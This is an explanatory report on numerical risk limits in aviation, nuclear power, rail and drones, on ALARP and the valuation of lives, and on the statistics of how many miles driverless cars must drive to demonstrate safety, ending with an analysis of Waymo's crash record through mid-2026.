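The best-known fixed limit comes from aviation. Designers of large airliners must show that each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those aboard, is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The number began with the accident record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

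1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The limit for all the systems together is therefore one catastrophic accident in ten million hours. The EU's indicative figure for automated vehicles is also one in ten million hours, but it counts individual deaths, whereas a single airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

Engineers meet the limit mainly through redundancy. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of failures disable both computers at once, for instance because they share a power supply, both will fail together about once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times worse than the limit. Because the calculation depends on the assumption of independence, regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

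This scheme does not assign software a failure probability. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out from other pumps of the same kind, but a software error is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right circumstances arise. Two computers running the same program will also fail in the same way at the same time. Aviation authorities concluded that nobody can reliably estimate how many errors remain in a program, so they assign software a level based on how much harm its failure could do. The highest level requires the most thorough reviews and tests. The one-in-a-billion calculation therefore covers the hardware, while confidence in the software rests largely on how it was developed. In a driverless car, where software handles perception and decisions, the calculation would leave out most of the risk.

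Nuclear limits are based on the effect of radiation on the body, and the standard model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, even at very low doses. In this model, each millisievert (mSv) raises the lifetime chance of a fatal cancer by about 0.005%, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review for the British government. The legal limit for workers is 20 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same as HSE's limit. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000.

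ONR also sets a lower "basic safety objective", below which its inspectors do not normally press for improvements. For people living near a nuclear site, this objective is a dose of 0.02 mSv a year, which ONR derived from the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from nature and medicine, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

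In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident of any kind. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the added risk should be no more than about 5 in 10 million a year.

The European railway principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) takes the death rate of the safest age group as its benchmark. That group is children aged about 5 to 15, and the railway standard puts their rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 a year. Because people use many technical systems at once, a new one may add at most a twentieth of this rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 lists MEM among the principles a carmaker may choose. MEM would be much stricter than PRB. If driverless cars did all American driving, they would have to stay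 near 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet with a rate of 0.2 would fail. A fixed limit can also become outdated. Child mortality in western Europe has roughly halved since the standard adopted its figure, so recalculating the limit would make it about twice as strict.

For drones, an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS uses a target of one death on the ground per million flight hours, which is meant to match the risk from aircraft with pilots. The expected number of deaths per hour is

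loss-of-control rate × people in the crash area × chance that a crash kills them

Suppose a falling drone would kill everyone within an area of 10 square metres, and the limit is one expected death per million flight hours. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.01 people on average, so the limit allows one loss of control per 10,000 hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it allows one per 100 hours. An operator can therefore meet the limit by using a better drone or choosing a less populated route. Robotaxi companies have the same choice when they decide where to begin service, although they have to operate where there are people.

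### Individual and societal risk

Limits on a person's annual risk of death apply to *individual risk*. *Societal risk* concerns how often an accident kills many people at once. Suppose a chemical works has 10,000 neighbours, and once in 2,000 years an explosion would kill 50 of them. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 400,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Many people would still object to the works, and HSE would consider the risk intolerable, because its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is once in 5,000 years.

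This criterion came from a decision about the area around Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived close to several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then used that level of risk as its reference point.

Analysts extend the criterion to other accidents with an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed 500 people would then be tolerable only once in 50,000 years.

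The faulty software update from the previous section had a 2% chance each year of killing 250 people. The curve would allow such an event once in 25,000 years, so the risk is 500 times too high, even though the fleet's average death rate is no higher than that of the human drivers it replaced. HSE intended the criterion only for industrial sites and warned that it might not suit even burst dams or crowded stadiums. A regulator could also argue that 250 deaths in separate crashes across a country are unlike 250 deaths in one explosion. But the deaths would share one cause and occur within days of each other, and a limit on individual risk would not reveal that danger.

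Public concern does not always match the measured risk. Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Such trips had a good safety record, but Britain introduced licences for the companies that run them because people expected very high standards from anyone who takes children into danger. In guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors not to enforce improvements where the only problem was societal risk. The state was stricter with the canoeing companies, although a chemical accident could kill far more people.

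### Pricing lives

Many people find ALARP offensive because it requires somebody to put a price on a life. HSE replies that its figure is the value of a small reduction in risk across many people. In 2001 it used £1 million per death prevented, which meant that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each pay £10, they spend £1 million and can expect to prevent one death, though nobody knows in advance whose. The figure is not what a court would award for a death or what a bereaved family would accept.

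Spending decisions also imply a price, even when people refuse to name one. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce mentions a £100 million tunnel on HS2, a British high-speed railway, that shields 300 bats. That is over £300,000 per bat, or about a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that explicit values make such decisions more consistent, and can increase safety spending in some areas while reducing it in others.

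The reply is less convincing when one group pays and another is in danger. A pedestrian gains nothing from the money that a robotaxi company saves on sensors, and nobody asked how much the pedestrian would pay to be safer. The disproportion factor and the upper limit on individual risk give the pedestrian some protection, and both would be hard to justify if the only aim were to get the most safety for the money.

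### Estimating deaths that have not happened

A cost-benefit calculation needs an estimate of how many deaths a measure would prevent, and for rare accidents that estimate may be poor. The fleet with 1.2 expected deaths a year has a 30% chance of having none in any one year. If its managers used a count of zero from such a year as their estimate, they would conclude that no sensor was worth buying. HSE warns about samples that are too small, and about records that go back too far, because technology changes. A driverless fleet can have both problems, since its older miles may have been driven by software that the company has replaced.

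The company usually addresses this with a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different assumptions. If the fleet's true death rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 per 100 million miles, the spending ceiling for the sensor ranges from 11.7 to 46.8 million dollars. At any rate in that range, the company should buy a sensor that costs 10 million a year and may refuse one that costs 50 million. At 20 million, the answer depends on the estimate. The burden of proof helps here, because a company that has to prove gross disproportion cannot do so with an estimate that might be four times too low.

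When nobody can estimate a probability, HSE recommends assuming a credible bad scenario and putting controls in place for it. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, a regulator can treat it as though it does. This protects people from unknown dangers, but it can be expensive if the danger turns out not to exist. It also shifts the argument from the probability to the choice of scenario.

### Who chooses the disproportion factor?

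Changing the disproportion factor from 1 to 10 raises the cost ceiling for the sensor from 7.8 to 78 million dollars. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations should determine the factor, and HSE leaves it to judgement in each case. Some lawyers doubt whether the disproportion has to be "gross". Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk* cites the Supreme Court case *Quantum v Baker*, in which Lord Mance called that test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

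The range has some logic, since it makes sense for the factor to be higher for someone who already bears a high risk and so has a stronger claim to protection. The Taskforce found that companies in the nuclear industry use a factor of about 10 at the upper safety level and 1 at the lower objective. The choice of factor affects only some decisions. Under any of these factors, the robotaxi company would have to buy a $5 million sensor and could refuse a $100 million one.

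The Taskforce's larger complaint is that ALARP works as a ratchet. One company adopts an expensive precaution, regulators come to see it as good practice, and the next company has to match it. In one case, the designers of a reactor added costly air filters that cut its emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. A 2006 update of nuclear inspectors' safety principles lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) criticises how industry uses such numerical targets more generally.

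A ratchet is useful when a precaution is cheap and the danger is real, since it stops companies from settling for what was acceptable ten years ago. It does harm when it delays something safer than what people use now. The Taskforce argued that delays to nuclear power mean burning more gas, which damages health and the climate. The same problem would arise if driverless cars were already much safer than human drivers and regulators kept adding requirements before letting them operate.

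The Taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality, but the UK government chose a milder reform. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026 and to have a panel of experts clarify the three regions of risk by June. It would leave the legal dose limits unchanged. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, and the final version is due in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

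Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported that the US nuclear regulator has proposed abolishing a 50-year-old rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", a close relative of ALARP. The radiation physicist Emily Caffrey told Brumfiel that the rule was a fair idea, but in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures and left unclear what was "reasonable". Without it, the dose limits would remain, but companies that met them would have much less reason to reduce doses further.

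### Limits that no test can confirm

A fixed limit avoids arguments about what is reasonable, but it may be too low to check. A thousand airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 330 years to complete a billion flight hours. Road tests of driverless cars have the same problem even when the limit is much less demanding.

Aviation engineers reply that the number is a design target. From it they work out that one computer is not enough, that two must not share a power supply, and which parts need the most reliable components. Each part can fail much more often than the target for the whole system, so they can test the parts separately, combine the results, and then check the design against experience in service. Airliners have become extremely safe under this system, though better training, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed.

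The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a fixed numerical limit can fail when a hazard is misclassified. Its software could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, so it did not class the malfunction as catastrophic. As a result, the regulators' strict limit for catastrophic failures did not apply to it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

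Driverless cars depend even more on such assumptions. Engineers can test a brake or a steering motor separately, but they cannot divide the judgement needed to cross a busy junction into independent parts with known failure rates. If a regulator sets a limit of one death per billion miles, calculations from component failure rates will not show whether a fleet meets it, so most of the evidence has to come from how the whole car drives.

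## Miles of driving needed to demonstrate safety

The simplest way to test a whole car is to drive it a set distance and pass it only if it never fails. If failure means a death, that distance is hundreds of millions of miles. Much of the debate is therefore about what else could count as evidence.

### The zero-failure test

Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of completing the mile without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For a fleet exactly at the regulator's limit, Rⁿ is the chance of passing by luck. The confidence level C is the chance that such a fleet fails:

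C = 1 − Rⁿ

A regulator who wants 95% confidence must make the test long enough for Rⁿ to fall to 5%. Solving for n gives the distance:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the human benchmark of one death every 92 million miles, the formula gives a target of 275 million miles. When F is tiny, ln(R) almost equals −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the required distance is roughly 3/F, or three times 92 million miles. This approximation is called the "rule of three". It also works in reverse, so a fleet that has driven 30 million miles without a death has shown only that its rate is below about one death per 10 million miles.

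The multiplier rises from 3 at 95% confidence to 4.6 at 99%. ISO 21448 contains the same formula, but its worked example uses 67% confidence, which lowers the multiplier to 1.1. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard sets no minimum confidence level.

A regulator can also require a longer test and allow a few deaths during it. This gives a safe fleet a better chance of passing without making it easier for an unsafe fleet to pass.

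| Deaths allowed | Miles needed at 95% confidence | Chance of passing for a fleet with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 25% |
| 2 | 578 million | 45% |
| 5 | 964 million | 65% |

The company has to choose how many deaths the test allows before it starts. Suppose it allows none, has one death within the required 275 million miles, and then extends the test to 435 million miles, the distance required when one death is allowed. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then have two ways to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test and require a new one.

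A sequential test avoids this problem because its designers plan from the start to check the results after every event and to stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. But it rarely shortens the distance needed when no failures occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the usual sequential test can require less driving than a zero-failure test only if the regulator tolerates about a 92% or higher chance of failing a good system.

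### RAND's three questions

When Kalra and Paddock studied this question in 2016, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. People would average about one reported injury over that distance, so nobody could tell from the record whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. Developers were already presenting test-driving data to Congress. Kalra and Paddock found that the number of miles needed depends on what the company wants to show.

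The 275 million miles show only that the death rate is no higher than the human one, and only if nobody dies. Since a real fleet will eventually have a death, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it must drive to estimate its rate to within 20%. If a fleet has had x deaths, chance alone makes the count vary by about √x. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. Setting that fraction to 0.2 gives the number of deaths:

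x = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96

At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers can take even longer. Suppose its true rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is

n = a × (z₁ + z₂)² / (h − a)²

where h is the human death rate per mile and a is the fleet's. For 95% confidence, z₁ is 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it detects an improvement that really exists. At 50% power z₂ is zero and the distance is 5 billion miles, but the test then misses a real improvement half the time. At 80% power z₂ is 0.842 and the distance is 11 billion miles.

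Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so demonstrating safety on those measures takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock converted the required miles into the time it would take 100 cars to drive them, running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million, 2 months | 1.6 million, 1 month |
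| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion, 400 years | 125 million, 5.7 years | 51 million, 2.3 years |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion, 500 years | 161 million, 7.3 years | 65 million, 3 years |

Large safety improvements are easier to prove than small ones. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths. A fleet 20% safer would average about 9, but chance would often move that count up or down by 3, so it would be hard to distinguish from the human count. A fleet 80% safer would average about 2, a count that human drivers would rarely match by chance. Longer tests help only slowly, because the gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the chance variation grows with its square root.

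Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for their 100 cars. Their formula is unreliable when a test involves only a few deaths. An exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a fleet 50% safer than human drivers and about 580 million for one 80% safer.

A regulator can also reduce the miles needed by accepting a weaker claim. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, in which a fleet only has to show that it is not much worse than human drivers. If the regulator tolerates a rate up to 10% above the human rate, a fleet that is actually 20% safer could pass with about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

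The best-known figures, such as the 400 years, depend on the imagined fleet of 100 cars. In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called that calculation "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked how to approve a car before mass use, when no such fleet exists. Judging a type of car that has already driven billions of miles is an easier problem. Both points are fair. The largest driverless fleet has now covered more miles than any of the injury or crash figures in the table, but a company with a new system still starts with zero miles.

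### The 1993 results on software

Software engineers had reached the same conclusion more than twenty years before RAND. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

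t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t equals the past failure-free period t₀, the chance of no further failure is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion such hours already observed, which would take one computer about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once could expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

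Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. Frequent bugs show up first, so each repair tends to remove a rarer bug than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system in which the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a small experimental program and estimated that, even if it continued perfectly, the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

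Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could replace testing. One candidate is the developer's track record. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next program won't be reliable enough, which is far too high for an airliner. Another is redundancy, where several teams write separate versions of the program. In experiments this helped less than expected, because different teams' versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof, like Mobileye's guarantee, applies only if its assumptions match the real world. Combining all this evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but in Littlewood and Strigini's view it still falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

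Cars have a much easier target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about one death every 3.7 million hours, so aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure is about 270 times stricter. A thousand cars driving day and night at that speed could complete the zero-failure test for deaths in about 15 months.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. For example, British nuclear guidelines of the time required assessors to assume that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide the remaining reliability. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that targets had grown stricter without matching progress in checking whether systems met them. The whole protection system of a planned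 British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B.

### Using what engineers already know

Developers know something about a driverless car before they put it on the road, and Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior, which the assessor updates as the miles accumulate. The result is the probability that the fleet is safe enough, which the zero-failure test does not provide.

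When there are no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, even among priors meant to express ignorance. With a flat prior, the fleet needs the same 275 million miles as before. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, it needs only about 176 million, because this prior gives more weight to rates near zero. The 99-million-mile difference comes from a mathematical convention, not from evidence about the cars.

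Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor does not need a complete prior, only three beliefs:

- The goal is a death rate that the engineers tried to reach, such as one a hundred times lower than the human rate.
- The prior confidence is the probability, before any driving on public roads, that the cars meet the goal. It might be 90%.
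- The floor is a rate that no car could beat, because tyres burst and engines fail even if the software is perfect. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

Confidence in the car's safety could come from simulations, or from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can check by conventional methods.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the fleet after the test. If the claim is that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, and nobody has died, this prior has only two points. It puts 90% of the probability on the highest death rate that meets the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. Putting that 10% at a much higher rate would be less cautious, because a fleet barely worse than human drivers is the hardest to detect, while a very dangerous one would soon have a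 death, so a clean record would quickly rule it out.

The odds that the fleet is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Death-free miles improve the odds because a dangerous fleet would be less likely to complete them:

9 × e^((h − g) × n) = 19

Here h is the human death rate per mile, and g is the goal. The solution is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. Zhao and colleagues also give the result for an assessor with only 10% confidence, and the same formula applies to other starting points.

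| Confidence in the goal before the test | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. The test is therefore weak, and most of the final 95% confidence comes from what the assessor believed beforehand. To accept 69 million miles as enough, a regulator would have to be 90% sure, before the car has driven in public, that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that justifying such strong beliefs is an unsolved problem. Their method keeps an assessor from accidentally adding further optimism, but it cannot show that the original 90% was right.

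With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the distance needed to support the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. An ordinary test that allows one death needs 435 million. The distance rises so much because the death changes the least favourable prior, which now puts the 90% at the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the idea that the cars are safe. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the distance would fall to about 920 million, but no one can measure which floor is right. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles would take 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a flat prior.

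### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Strigini concedes that this assumption is normally wrong, but still finds the calculations useful because they show how little a company can claim even in the best case.

Miles are not independent when cars share software faults. If a fault appears only during a power cut, a test in a year without power cuts gives no evidence about that fault, however many miles the fleet drives.

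Software updates make it harder to accumulate enough miles. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. If each version counts as a new system, none accumulates more than 30 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers. Counting the miles driven on all versions together avoids this problem, but assumes that no update has made the cars less safe.

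Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended their method to cover a new version of the system or a move to a new city in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Besides the original beliefs, the assessor states how confident they are that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million death-free miles, and with 80% confidence it needs another 170 million.

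Past a certain point, a better record in the old city makes the test in the new one longer. The assessor has to consider the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in the old city but dangerous in the new one, and a very long clean record leaves this as one of the few pessimistic explanations that still fit the evidence. The effect seems strange, but it is sensible to worry that a car might be excellent only on the streets it knows.

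Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which lengthened the zero-failure test from about 173 million miles to 275 million. It includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile, so excluding them would lengthen the test further. The human crash rate is also uncertain because some crashes go unreported, and one estimate that includes them raises the rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A test that allowed for uncertainty in the benchmark would need more miles than any of RAND's figures.

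### Counting common events

Developers can shorten a test by counting something more common than deaths. They can calculate the acceptable rate of a dangerous behaviour by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the chance that the behaviour leads to harm. Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason. Another car is close behind one time in ten, its driver cannot avoid a collision in one in ten of those cases, and one collision in a hundred is fatal, so one unnecessary braking in 10,000 causes a death. If this were the only hazard, the car could brake this way once every 9,200 miles and still match the death rate of human driving, and a zero-failure test would take only about 27,500 miles.

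The result is accurate only if the three probabilities are. If one braking in 1,000 is fatal, a fleet that just meets the limit will kill ten times as many people as the calculation predicts. The probabilities can also depend on the car, because a cautious car may leave different gaps than human drivers do, or brake at different moments. Data from an older model may therefore be misleading.

Injuries are a more direct proxy for deaths, but they have a similar weakness. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death. Suppose a fleet causes 80% fewer injuries per mile. If the ratio of injuries to deaths stays the same, deaths also fall by 80%. But the fleet might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still make rare mistakes at high speed. If it caused one death for every ten injuries, it would cause 1.54 deaths per 100 million miles, 41% more than human drivers.

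Disengagements, when a test car hands control to its human driver, are even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months and estimated that the median distance to the next one was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such trends useful for planning tests but potentially dangerous as a measure of safety. A company could improve the figure by telling its drivers to intervene less. If the latest update has made the car worse, the trend also won't show it until the next failure.

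### Simulation and importance sampling

Developers can accumulate miles much faster in simulation than on the road. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If a simulated mile were as good as a real one, the simulated total would already have exceeded the 8.8 billion miles that RAND calculated are needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

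Much of the simulated distance would be uneventful, so developers concentrate on dangerous situations. Importance sampling does this without distorting the final estimate. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road once in 10,000 miles. The developer simulates a million miles and makes it happen in half of them, which is 5,000 times too often. If the car hits the pedestrian 50 times, each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

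50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 crash per 100 million miles

In ordinary driving, the company would need about 100 million miles to see one such crash.

The correction depends on knowing how often pedestrians really step out. If they do so once in 2,000 miles, the true crash rate is five times higher. The method also cannot find situations that nobody included. Betschinske and colleagues suggest also using it to plan difficult routes for real test drives, but found no published example. The right weights for a real route are hard to calculate because so many things vary, including the shape of the road, the weather and the traffic.

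European researchers are working on the problem of missing situations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a system that lets developers search several countries' scenario databases together. It also describes plans to measure how well the results cover an ODD. The number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, so coverage will always be partial. The simulator also needs checking against track and road tests, since its models of sensors and other road users may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once tests become easy to run in large numbers, the main doubts are whether the simulated world is accurate and whether the software that marks each run as a pass or a failure is correct.

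In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road tests, including those above, and found substantial shortcomings or missing steps in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads. They also recommend a neutral prior until the industry agrees on how to quantify earlier experience, which would rule out the reduction to 69 million miles for now. This rule is sensible for a regulator who has to treat competing companies alike, although it means ignoring real knowledge about a well-designed car.

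### Releasing cars in stages

If no company can finish the test before launch, the remaining option is to launch on a small scale and treat early service as part of the test. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects, with rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence comes in.

Suppose a regulator first allows 10 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths and 8 reported injuries over that distance. Even a fleet ten times as deadly would average only about one death, so the regulator will learn almost nothing about deaths, but may learn a lot about injuries. A fleet with the human injury rate would have less than a 2% chance of causing two or fewer injuries, so a record that good would be strong evidence that the fleet's injury rate is lower.

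Littlewood and Strigini's formula can also be used to decide how far to expand deployment at each step. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another 100 million without one is one in two. The chance of another 900 million is one in ten. Doubling the mileage at each step is therefore much more cautious than moving straight from a pilot to national sales.

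In a staged release, the safety record from one stage may not apply to the next, because companies usually expand into new cities, weather and speeds while updating their software. Staged release also relies on the regulator to notice problems quickly and be willing to shrink the fleet. The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after launch, and a European research project called CERTAIN, due to run until 2028, is developing ways to monitor vehicles continuously, including after software updates.

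People on the road during the early stages also bear a risk that nobody has yet measured well. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that society might set a less demanding requirement for a system early in its working life, but they argued that this should be an openly political decision about acceptable risk, and that technical evidence should not be overstated to disguise it.

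## The driverless safety record through 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost as far as RAND's zero-failure test for deaths requires. They have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same city streets. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and other companies publish too little data for anyone to compare their cars with human drivers.

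### Waymo's figures

Waymo drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. For each kind of crash, it publishes a percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the approximate counts below.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
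|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

These intervals treat the benchmark as exact and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count. The ends of the interval for serious crashes correspond to true rates that would produce an average of 0.6 and 8.8 such crashes over this distance. At the lower rate, the chance of three or more serious crashes would be one in forty, as would the chance of three or fewer at the higher rate.

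Results for a single city can be much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and counts each vehicle in a crash rather than each crash. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there.

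Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are in those comparisons.

"Regardless of fault" means that a crash counts no matter who caused it. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Such a crash belongs in Waymo's total even though its car was standing still. The human benchmark also includes crashes that drivers didn't cause, so excluding them only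 for Waymo would bias the comparison.

The count of serious injuries is provisional because Waymo marks a crash "unknown" until a police report confirms that it was serious. The Scottsdale crash was apparently not yet in the total, since Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, and a 2025 death in Tempe accounts for it. Adding the Scottsdale crash would lower the overall reduction from 95% to 93%.

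Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Police records omit untouched vehicles too, so the rule is consistent, but it can hide harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. If driverless cars cause more crashes of this kind than people do, Waymo's comparison won't show the difference.

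### The insurance institute's check

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tested Waymo's record with a different method. They removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

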